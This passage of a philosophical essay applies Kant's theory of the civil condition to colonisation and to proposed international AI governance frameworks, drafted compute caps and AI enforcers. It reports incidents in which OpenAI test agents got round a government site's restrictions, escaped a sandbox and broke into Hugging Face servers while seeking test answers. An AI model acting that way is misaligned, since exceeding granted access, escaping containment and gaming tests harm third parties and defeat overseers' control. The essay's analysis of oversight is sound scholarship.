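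This excludes forced colonies more firmly than the other two answers do, but it has a serious drawback. Milioni points out that if the herders and the settlers have frameworks that do not connect, the herders have no claims against the settlers either. The settlers should still make honest contracts, but only because European law requires it. Flikschuh's reading also fits poorly with §42, where Kant makes the duty depend on unavoidable contact and does not mention farming or property in land. Herders who have to share the only well for fifty miles with other herders need a judge as much as Anna did.

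Milioni's solution is to treat the connection between state and territory as contingent. Scholars such as Stilz have argued that a Kantian state needs a territory because people create the duty to form a state by appropriating land, and on that view nomads can enter a civil condition only by settling down. Milioni replies that Kant defines a state as a union of people under laws of right (6:313), and people can make laws, judge disputes and enforce rulings while moving between pastures. If the herders do all this, colonists who force them into a new order are attacking an existing civil condition, just as they would be if they invaded Clara's valley. She grants that this departs somewhat from what Kant may have believed.

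Her answer does the most to make Kant consistent, because it applies one standard to everyone. But it protects only peoples who have something like common institutions. The argument about who brought about the contact and Stilz's point about who is judging still apply to the others, though there may be very few of them.

### After the settlers have stayed

Neither of those arguments helps much two hundred years later, when the colonists' descendants have nowhere else to go. In a 2000 article that Thomason discusses, Waldron concludes that the two peoples must then form a common civil condition. Kant never makes the duty depend on how people came to live side by side, so the descendants of the settlers and of the people they dispossessed must agree on a fair way to share the land.

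Thomason replies that colonists always acted for a state that wanted land, not just as individuals, and that a state may not "civilise" a people by force, even if one individual may make another enter a civil condition. She calls peoples such as the herders proto-states. They can make treaties with states, they have at least a provisional right to their land, which they may hold in common, and Kant counts them among the nations. Colonial conquest was therefore a kind of war, and a peace treaty between the parties ought to follow a war.

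Many such treaties were only truces in Kant's sense, because one side kept its reasons for a later war. Thomason gives the example of the United States, which made treaties with the Cherokee and other tribes in 1785 and then, with the Indian Removal Act of 1830, set about taking their land. The violence was so one-sided that the government alone decided when to stop it and whether to start again. She concludes that a lasting peace requires the state to recognise the people's right to self-government and to bind itself by its own law not to interfere.

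Waldron is right that past wrongs do not dissolve the duty to live under common law. A wrongful beginning did not release Bernd from the valley's court, and people who share a river need a way to settle who may draw from it. But the conqueror's legal order has no better claim to settle this than the other people's does, particularly if that people has kept its own institutions. The two could set up a joint court for the river and otherwise leave each other alone. Their need to share the river would not justify the larger people in requiring the smaller one to accept its schools, marriage law and land registry as well.

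## Would an AI-enforced framework be a civil condition?

A joint court for one river is a small version of the framework of binding rules and institutions that some people now propose for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer in one country could affect people everywhere, and no authority stands over all developers. In an AI-enforced framework, AI systems would do some of the work of officials. They might monitor the computing centres where companies train new models and shut down any training that the rules forbid. Kant and the commentators discussed so far write about persons and states, so applying their tests to such a framework goes beyond their own claims.

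### What exists so far

By late November 2026, companies and governments had agreed on little more than promises and talks. On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Nobody can enforce the accord in law, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. The accord therefore resembles a promise between Anna and Bernd to act in good faith.

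Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. He is not a holdout in Kant's sense, because the accord offers no common lawgiver, judge or enforcer for him to refuse. American courts already have authority over both Microsoft and the companies that signed.

No court has such authority over the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination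 on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Kant would say that the two states are still in a state of nature with each other, even if they warn each other of accidents.

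*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only one binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024. The convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duties aimed at the capabilities of the most powerful models.

### A draft treaty and those who stay out

Researchers have drafted much stricter rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction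 of humanity.

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². States must also keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility open to inspection.

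Only parties to the agreement may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Parties must help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent outsiders from developing it. The draft encourages them to look for dangerous projects in other countries. If they find one, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues would also attract states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

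This resembles the choice in Kant's 1795 note between joining and leaving. A state that stays out has to give up dangerous AI, much as the mill owner could take down his dam, but it keeps its own laws and government. Kant's view of states makes this requirement easier to defend than forcing the state to join.

However, the coalition also decides what counts as dangerous. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. States that sign the agreement accept this presumption. If the coalition applied it to outsiders, they would count as a threat by definition, whereas Anna had to produce evidence that the mill owner could cut off her water.

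Human inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would do most of the enforcement under this draft. The draft also envisages tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. An AI-enforced framework would automate much more of the enforcement.

### Whose purposes does it serve?

People with very different aims could all agree to a rule that nobody may build a system capable of destroying everyone, but not to a rule that AI must promote economic growth or spread the founders' political values. An enforcer that carried out the second kind of rule would be despotic in Kant's sense, however good the results.

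The draft agreement does fairly well on this test because its central prohibition also binds the founders. The United States and China would have to stop the largest training runs, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead.

The draft does worse on who applies the rules. It makes the United States and China the only initial members of its Executive Council so that decision-making power reflects geopolitical realities. Inspectors representing both countries must approve in writing any training run that requires approval, wherever it takes place. Other states have no comparable veto over American or Chinese runs. This may be the only way to get the two strongest developers to sign, but their strength does not entitle them to govern anyone else, just as Anna's twenty armed men gave her no title in the valley.

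### One system with three powers

The council would set policy and appoint and recall the head of the technical body that runs the agreement. The technical body would propose changes to the rules, keep a list of permitted training methods and order pauses in training. In an emergency, its head could change the thresholds for thirty days without the council's approval. The draft also commits the parties to a process for resolving disputes. But any inspection of a suspected site would need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

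Earlier arms control treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, also left each side to verify the other's compliance. That arrangement suits two states that distrust each other and have agreed on limits. It is a poor model for a body that claims authority over third parties, because those parties depend on two powers that make and apply the rules and can exempt themselves from inspection.

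An AI enforcer could end up with all three powers. Suppose the valley replaces its officers with a machine that measures the stream and closes each household's sluice once it has drawn its share. If the legislature sets the shares and a judge can have a sluice reopened, the machine is a tool of the executive, and Kant's argument gives no reason to object to it. It may even be better than Anna's cousin, who might favor relatives.

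Suppose the same machine also decides whether Bernd's second orchard counts as a household need, and rewrites the rule whenever the results look odd. Bernd can then no longer point to any difference between what the law requires and what the machine does. His objections might change its output, but he couldn't show anyone else that it had broken the law.

Dividing the work among three copies of one model would change little, because the copies would probably make the same mistakes, and whoever could retrain one could retrain them all. Three separate powers need offices that can rule against one another. Even a flawless record wouldn't remove the need for this separation, because developers replace their models, and a good version can be followed by a bad one, as Marcus Aurelius was by Commodus.

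Someone still rules when a machine enforces the law. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, notes that relations between a person and a bot have so far been reducible to relations between people, such as the user and those who design or deploy the bot. He argues that people can properly govern through algorithms if they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. A holdout should therefore ask who can retrain the enforcer or switch it off, and what law limits them.

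Ripstein's account of assurance relies mainly on remedies that would be useless after human extinction, so a framework meant to prevent extinction has to act beforehand. This creates a further difficulty, because a system that stops a training run within seconds leaves no time for a hearing. The stop is easier to defend if it is temporary and if a court outside the system's control can soon lift it and award compensation for a mistake. Bombing a computing centre on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, since no later ruling could bring back anyone who died.

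### Standing for latecomers

The draft allows the council to admit more members and invite selected states to its discussions. But it does not guarantee a council vote to states that join later, even though the rules bind them from the day they join.

Taiwan would be in a worse position. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates joining any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is practical, but it would give Taiwan the duties of a party to the agreement without the standing of one.

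Equality in Kant's sense requires that a newcomer be able to bring a complaint on the same terms as the founders, though not that every state vote on every decision. If the democratic critics of Ripstein are right, the newcomer also needs a part in making the law. The paper defends the small council because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes. This is a good reason to let a small body respond to emergencies, but it does not explain why the same body should also set the thresholds when there is no emergency.

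### Rules that nobody can change

In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:327), Kant returns to his argument against permanent creeds and says that no people can resolve never to make further progress in its insight into matters of faith. He adds that a lawgiver cannot decide for a people what it cannot decide for itself. Rules about AI are especially likely to need correcting, because people have to write them before they know much about the systems they will cover, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

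The proposed agreement would keep its restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. One sign that this point had been reached would be a research field that had succeeded for years in making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Kant could accept a long prohibition with a stated reason for ending it, but somebody has to decide when that reason applies. Either founding state can veto a change to the thresholds, so one of them could keep a limit in place after the danger had passed simply because it benefited from the limit.

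An AI enforcer could make this problem worse. Unpopular laws sometimes lapse because officials stop enforcing them, but a system built to resist all interference might go on enforcing a rule that everybody had come to reject, and no people could agree to such an arrangement. But a system that anyone can easily alter is also easy to capture. Founders can guard against this by protecting the procedure for changing the rules instead of the rules themselves. For example, they could require several independent bodies to approve each change in public after a waiting period, as long as that period eventually ends.

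Kant's argument can also be used against people who refuse any framework. A developer who builds a system that nobody can ever regain control of has decided for all later generations far more thoroughly than any assembly of clergy could. The argument therefore supports rules against irreversible steps, provided that later generations can reverse the rules.

### A civil condition or only a treaty?

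Even a framework that passed all these tests would cover only AI, while a civil condition normally settles disputes of every kind. It could still be a civil condition if, as Fulda holds, people can be in a state of nature over a single dispute. A court for AI could then end the state of nature over AI, as a joint court would over the river, but only if there were also a lawgiver and an enforcer for AI.

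The draft agreement is closer to a treaty. States promise one another to restrain companies and researchers through their own agencies and penalties, and the council acts only when its members agree. The parties may become safer, and they may jointly defend themselves against an outsider who threatens them. But if the coalition is a private association in Ripstein's sense, it cannot bind outsiders, and adding more states does not make it an omnilateral will, even if it is large enough to force outsiders to comply.

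If the founders instead gave the framework enough force to hold every state to its rules, it would in effect be a world state, which Kant thought states may enter only voluntarily. An enforcer that could overcome the American or Chinese army could also impose its rulings on borders and taxes, even if its charter limited it to AI. And since transformative AI would affect work, medicine and war, a body that regulated every use of it would soon regulate much of life.

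The founders can reduce this danger by limiting the enforcer's powers to the subject it governs. A mechanism that only prevents chips from exceeding a limit is easier to confine than an AI system that can act anywhere to prevent violations. However, a narrow mechanism leaves more enforcement to states, so the framework again depends on what the strongest states are willing to do.

### If only one framework can work

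Kant's postulate requires people to enter "some" civil constitution, so a holdout can accept the need for common rules on AI and still ask for different ones. The best reply to him is that there can be only one effective framework:

1. Developers of transformative AI can affect people everywhere, and those people have nowhere to go to escape the effects.
2. They all therefore need a common order, at least on this subject.
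3. An order that leaves out even one capable developer gives nobody assurance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.
4. Two frameworks with separate enforcers would be in a state of nature with each other.
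5. Only one framework can therefore be effective. If founders have a sound one ready and there is no time to build another, refusing it amounts to refusing any.

The argument works well against a developer who says he would join a framework only if it exempted his own laboratory, because he is not offering a common order. It also works once a framework is operating and gives everyone equal standing, as order A did in the valley.

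But the argument doesn't show that the founders may choose the terms. The valley could also have only one highest court, but that didn't entitle Anna to choose the judge. A worldwide limit of 10²⁴ operations excludes one ten times lower, just as order A excluded order B, but either limit could apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues leave the thresholds and the council's membership open to negotiation. If there can be only one framework, choosing it fairly matters even more, because people who dislike the result cannot set up another.

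Founders also cannot use the argument if they have made every other framework impossible, for example by buying up the world's chips or sabotaging a rival proposal. Holdouts would then lack an alternative because of what the founders did. People might still have to obey the resulting order once it worked, but that would not make its founding rightful.

An emergency is harder. If somebody is weeks away from completing a dangerous system, the rest of the world has no time to compare constitutions first. The founders may then have good reason to halt the training and impose a provisional limit before everyone has agreed on how to choose a permanent one. The emergency does not justify the founders giving themselves permanent seats. Letting the limit expire after a year would be a mistake, because holdouts could simply wait. A better rule would keep the limit in force but end the founders' special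 powers on a fixed date, so that they too had a reason to agree on permanent institutions.

### What a minimal framework still has to settle

Founders can avoid many disputes by settling fewer questions. A minimal framework would forbid only what endangers everybody, and leave open what AI is for, how people should share the profits and which values AI systems should express. People who disagree about all of these questions could still accept the framework, and a holdout would find it harder to describe it as somebody else's project. Later generations would also have fewer decisions to undo.

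Even a minimal framework has to specify the limit, who measures compliance and what the enforcer may do to a violator. It also needs a court for disputed cases, terms for admitting newcomers and a procedure for changing or ending the rules. All of this must be settled before the founding, because otherwise people cannot tell what they are joining.

The framework also needs a rule for what people already possess, and no such rule is neutral. Scher and colleagues estimate that, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. Their draft would stop anyone from training another model on that scale or training the existing ones much further. People could keep using the existing ones, partly because nobody can take back a model that its developer has released to the public. But a country without a powerful model of its own could fairly say that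 the prohibition favours whoever built first, as order A did in the valley.

Kant gives some weight to prior possession, so the founders need not hand over their models just because others have none. But prior possession does not settle what share of the benefits they may keep. They could meet much of the complaint by giving newcomers access to the non-public models on the same terms as their own citizens. Otherwise, people in other countries could use those models only with the founders' permission.

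## Four refusals judged step by step

The holdout from an AI framework might be a company, a state, a community with no AI industry, or a bloc with its own framework. Founders who want to force any of them to join must answer the same questions Anna faced about Bernd: whether the refusal is a wrong, whether the parties can avoid each other, who may compel the holdout, which order it must enter, and whether it already lives under law. The founders' case fails at the first answer that favours the holdout, though some readers of Kant would continue to the remaining questions.

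Assume that the founders offer a sound framework. It binds them too, separates lawmaking, judging and enforcement, gives newcomers equal standing and lets later generations change the rules. Without these features, any of the four holdouts could object to the framework itself.

### A company that defies its own state's law

A legislature requires AI developers to let inspectors test large models before release. One company thinks the inspectors are incompetent, locks them out and releases its model anyway.

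The company does wrong, but it does not refuse to live under a common lawgiver, judge and enforcer, which is the wrong Kant's argument depends on. It already shares all three with everyone in the country whom its model might harm. The argument for compelling Bernd therefore fails here at the first question, and the state does not need it. Officials can fine the company or close its computing centre, if the statute gives them that power, without proving that the company and its neighbours cannot avoid each other.

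Ordinary law also gives the company remedies that Anna could not give Bernd. The company can challenge the inspectors in court, appeal against the fine and campaign to repeal the statute. Ordinary law also rules out private force. If frightened citizens broke in and smashed the company's chips, they could not cite Kant's permission in §8, because they could have gone to court.

When no statute covers a new danger, people are still not in a state of nature, because they have a legislature that can pass one. Until it does, a company that releases an untested model may be reckless, and a court may hold it liable under older rules, but the company is not refusing to enter a civil condition.

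Ripstein, Waldron and defenders of a world state can all accept this verdict. Waldron would add that the company must comply even if it is right about the inspectors. The case becomes harder if the company moves its chips and staff to a country without such a law, because the people it endangers at home then have to take their complaint to another state.

### A state whose AI agents reach computers abroad

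Suppose that state refuses to join the framework. It lets its companies train the most capable AI systems and promises that they will harm nobody abroad. Kant doubted the worth of such promises. He writes that if a state declares it will not go to war with others but accepts no authority above itself, it is unclear what its confidence in its own rights rests on, unless a free federation takes the place of common law (8:356). Other states may therefore demand that it join them in a common order. On Kant's view, it does wrong by wanting to stay in a lawless condition, even if its promise is sincere.

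The founders can point to an incident in Australia to show that contact is real. In June 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and told it to research public spending on medicine. An Australian government website blocked the agent from some of the information it was looking for. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got round the restrictions and entered the infrastructure behind the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server, but did not reach any individual's medical data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox.

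The damage was slight but enough to prove contact, because Kant's test is whether one party can affect the other. The delay matters more. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies could decide whether to report such breaches. Australia had only as much security as a foreign company chose to give it, which is Kant's complaint about a lawless neighbour. It also lacked assurance in Ripstein's sense, which depends on remedies, because nobody can seek a remedy for an intrusion they do not know about.

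A larger attack took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*. They were looking for the test answers online, and 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible to solve as intended.

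OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the attack. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) describes Hugging Face as based in New York, so the attack is poor evidence of contact across borders, and American courts can deal with a dispute between the two companies. But it shows that a developer can fail to contain its agents and fail to notice that they have got out.

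That affects whether the state can leave the others' vicinity, as the mill owner could by taking down his dam. The state could offer to keep its agents at home. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. If so, the state can keep this promise only by not running such agents or by running them on machines with no outside connection. If it does neither, the founders have shown that the parties cannot avoid each other.

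Australia and any other state whose computers the agents could reach have a complaint against the holdout. On Ripstein's reading, danger to people's bodies gives nobody a title to make others enter a civil condition, so he would ask whether these states dispute anything besides safety. They do, because files and servers are external things. A founding state that runs similar agents has no better title than the holdout, which could make the same demand of it.

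The founders' case fails at the last question because the holdout has its own legislature and courts, and on Kant's account states have outgrown the kind of coercion that Anna could use on Bernd. The other states may keep asking it to join and offer it good terms, but they may not force it to join.

### Defence without subjection

They may still defend themselves. The simplest measures stay within a state's own borders, such as taking systems off the internet if they do not need to be on it, or making rules for companies that do business there. According to The Standard, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that AI companies would have to report breaches and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on them. His government plans to introduce the legislation next year. These rules subject companies to Australian law for what they do to Australians,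 without changing the American constitution or making the United States join anything.

Kant also describes how a state can injure others without attacking them. A state that borrows without limit to pay for its wars will eventually go bankrupt and cause losses to other states that did nothing to deserve them. Kant calls this a public injury and says other states are at least justified in allying against such a state (8:346). A state that lets its companies run uncontrolled AI agents acts similarly, because it takes the benefits and leaves part of the risk to people abroad. An alliance could share warnings of intrusions, block the agents' traffic and refuse to sell the state chips. If an attack were under way, the allies could disable the machines it came from.

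It is less clear what they may do about capability that nobody has yet misused. On the previous page, Kant remarks that other states would see a state's hoarding of treasure as a threat of war, and that this would drive them to attack first if it were not so hard to tell how rich a state is. He seems to offer this as a prediction, to explain why hoarding is dangerous. A large stock of AI chips could have the same effect, and large computing centres may be easier to count than gold. That is a reason to agree on inspections early, but it does not permit a neighbour to bomb a computing centre whenever its estimate of the stock rises.

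In practice, one can tell defence from subjection by asking when the force would end. If the allies will stop once the agents stop getting out, they are defending themselves. If they mean to continue until the state accepts their council's authority over its research, they are forcing it into a framework. They would have a stronger case against a state that had signed a treaty to contain its agents and then openly broke it, because they could treat it as Kant's unjust enemy. They could then take away its power to do this again and, on the usual translation of §60, make its people adopt a constitution less favourable to war, but they still could not force it to join their framework.

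Defence can fail. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open Chinese model, because the leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data. A state with few experts and no powerful model of its own may find that closing websites and passing laws is not enough. Readers who want a world state have their best argument here. They can argue that a state in this position will have no security until some common authority can reach the source of the intrusions. They would continue past the last question and allow the others to compel the holdout. But they have to explain who may do the compelling, and the states strong enough to try are mostly the ones whose companies build the agents.

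### A community that builds no advanced AI

An island state that trains no large models and hosts no large computing centres might refuse to join the framework. Its people distrust AI and want to be left alone. The founders reply that everyone must join because the danger is global.

These people do not contribute to the danger, though it may well be global. Their refusal is a wrong only if they can affect the founders, and so far they cannot. The founders can affect them a good deal, so the islanders are in the same position toward the founders as Anna was toward Bernd when he lived at the source of her stream. Under the note at 8:349, the weaker party has the complaint. Compulsion fails here on the question of whether the parties can avoid each other, because the founders can avoid any danger from the island by leaving it as it is.

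The founders might say that the island could start building AI later, but so could anybody, and the presumption of innocence protects people who have not done anything yet. They might also complain that the island benefits from protection against a catastrophe without helping to provide it. That may be unfair, but on Kant's view the founders cannot compel the islanders just because safety does them good, as Anna could not compel Bernd just because a judge would do him good.

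The verdict would change if there were evidence of any one of three things: that the island invited developers who wanted to do training the framework forbids, that it supplied something forbidden projects need, such as smuggled chips, or that people there ran agents built on models anyone can download. The last is a real possibility. After the Hugging Face attack, Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told reporters that breaches of this sort did not require the latest models, Geo News reports. An attack can therefore come from a country that builds no models of its own.

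In each of these cases the founders could act against the particular activity. Under Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders, the islanders have a duty not to undermine a just framework, but they do not have the duties of members. The founders could insist that the island turn away a developer on the run, for example, but not that it pay for the inspectors or adopt the framework's rules for its schools and hospitals. The island could satisfy the founders by closing its harbour to the chips.

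The framework may create the contact that its founders then use to justify compulsion. An AI enforcer that watches for hidden projects has to look everywhere, including on the island's networks, and the founders claim that their ban on building advanced AI binds the islanders too. In a sense the parties now can't avoid each other, but only because the founders have arrived, like the European colonists who sailed into other people's neighbourhood. Moving in next to others doesn't give anyone a right to compel them.

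Kant knew that such arrangements could begin modestly. In India, he writes, the Europeans brought in foreign troops on the pretext that they only wanted to set up trading posts, and oppression, famine and war followed (8:358–359). Under Kant's account of hospitality, strangers have only a right to visit and to try to start relations with the inhabitants. To stay as guests, they need a special agreement. By the same standard, the founders may send an envoy to explain the framework and ask for inspections, and the islanders may refuse the request but may not harm him.

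Suppose the founders cannot withdraw, perhaps because their AI systems run the cables, ships and banks on which everyone depends. The islanders are then entitled to a court where they can complain about a monitor that shuts down their hospital by mistake, and to a say in the rules that bind them. The founders must offer both, but they may not require the islanders to accept membership as a condition. Ripstein would first ask for a disputed thing or contract. Waldron might go further over time, since he holds that the duty to live under common law does not depend on how people came to live side by side. After a few generations of extensive dealings, he could expect the island and the founders to settle their conflicts under common rules.

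A defender of a world state would say that the islanders have to join eventually, because nobody's rights are conclusive until all states belong to a universal union. But this is a reason for everyone, including the founders, to enter a general legal order, not one specific to AI. The founders would have to put their own borders and fisheries under the same authority before they could complain that the island had stayed out.

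### A bloc with a rival framework

The founders' framework forbids all training runs above a certain size. A bloc of other states thinks this limit is too strict and proposes a framework that would let developers exceed it if independent inspectors approved. The bloc's framework would cover the whole world, bind the bloc's own companies and have its own court. The bloc agrees that developers everywhere need common, enforceable rules, and it asks the founders to join.

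If the offer is genuine, the bloc commits no wrong that could justify compelling it, so the founders' case fails at the first question. The bloc is in the same position as Bernd when he offered to enter order B, and the founders are refusing its proposal just as it is refusing theirs. Even if only one framework can work, that does not decide between the two.

A bloc could make such an offer to gain time while its companies keep training, but the founders can judge the offer by what the bloc does. A bloc that is ready to accept law should be willing to stop at once anything that both frameworks forbid. The two sides would then disagree only about training runs that one framework allows and the other forbids. Each side could suspend these for a few months while a panel that neither controls proposes a limit. The founders should be wary if the bloc objects to every possible panel. But if the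 founders reject any procedure that could end in the bloc's framework, they are the ones insisting on their own judgment.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant seems to allow more than one starting point for the league of states. He hopes that it will spread gradually through "several such associations" (8:356). But he may mean only that more and more states will join a single league, so the phrase is weak support for rival frameworks. On either reading, he expects the league to grow because states join it.

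Waldron's argument could help the founders if their framework were already working, as order A was in the valley. But the framework would have this advantage over the rival only if the bloc's companies were already taking disputes to its court on equal terms.

If the offer is a sham, the founders have shown that the bloc refuses common law. They may then defend themselves against any danger its systems pose, but they may not use force beyond that, because the bloc's members are states with laws of their own. A defender of a world state would allow more. On that reading, the two sides may not remain in a state of nature with each other, and each could be made to accept a fair way of choosing one order. But no third party is strong enough to make them accept it, and if one side forced the other, that side would also decide what counted as fair.

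### The verdicts compared

None of these philosophers wrote about AI frameworks, so the table applies their arguments to cases they did not consider. "World-state reading" means the version of Kant's claim under which states may force one another into a common order.

| Holdout | Ripstein | Waldron | World-state reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that defies its own state's law | The state may enforce the law, and Kant's permission is not needed | The same, even if the law is mistaken | The same |
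| A state whose agents reach computers abroad | Others may defend themselves and ask for a court, but may not impose one | It should accept common rules on intrusions, but the argument does not show that others may force a state to do so | Others may force it into a common order |
| A community that builds no advanced AI | No compulsion without a disputed thing or contract | No compulsion now, but it must not undermine a just framework | It must eventually enter a universal legal order, and so must the founders |
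| A bloc with a rival framework | No compulsion into the founders' version | Both sides need one settlement, and an order that already works for both has priority | Others may force both sides to agree on one order, but not on the founders' terms |

### Common mistakes

Three mistakes can make each of these cases look easier for the founders than it is.

- **Taking danger for refusal of law.** OpenAI's agents were dangerous, but according to The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. Danger permits defence, and it may be a good reason to pass a law, but it doesn't prove that anybody refuses to obey one. The reverse mistake is also possible. A laboratory with an excellent safety record may still refuse to let anyone else judge its work, and on Kant's view its record does not excuse it.
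- **Taking refusal of one framework for refusal of every framework.** A missing signature does not reveal why someone declined to sign. Founders should ask the holdout which common rules it would accept, who should apply them, and whether it would obey a ruling against itself. If it has a serious answer, they are dealing with a disagreement about terms. If it would accept only a judge who could never rule against it, they have found a real refusal.
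- **Treating states as persons.** Kant invites this mistake, because he says that peoples organised as states can be judged like individuals in the state of nature (8:354). But the duty to enter a civil condition belongs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, to every rational being, together with the innate right to freedom. A state is a society of such beings, whom nobody except the state itself may command, and Kant compares annexing it to grafting a tree that has its own roots onto another (8:344). When founders say that a country "refuses", they are talking about millions of people who already have courts and laws, and who may not agree with one another about the framework. A company is a different matter. It may be richer than many states, but it lives under the law of one, and it cannot claim a state's exemption from being compelled.
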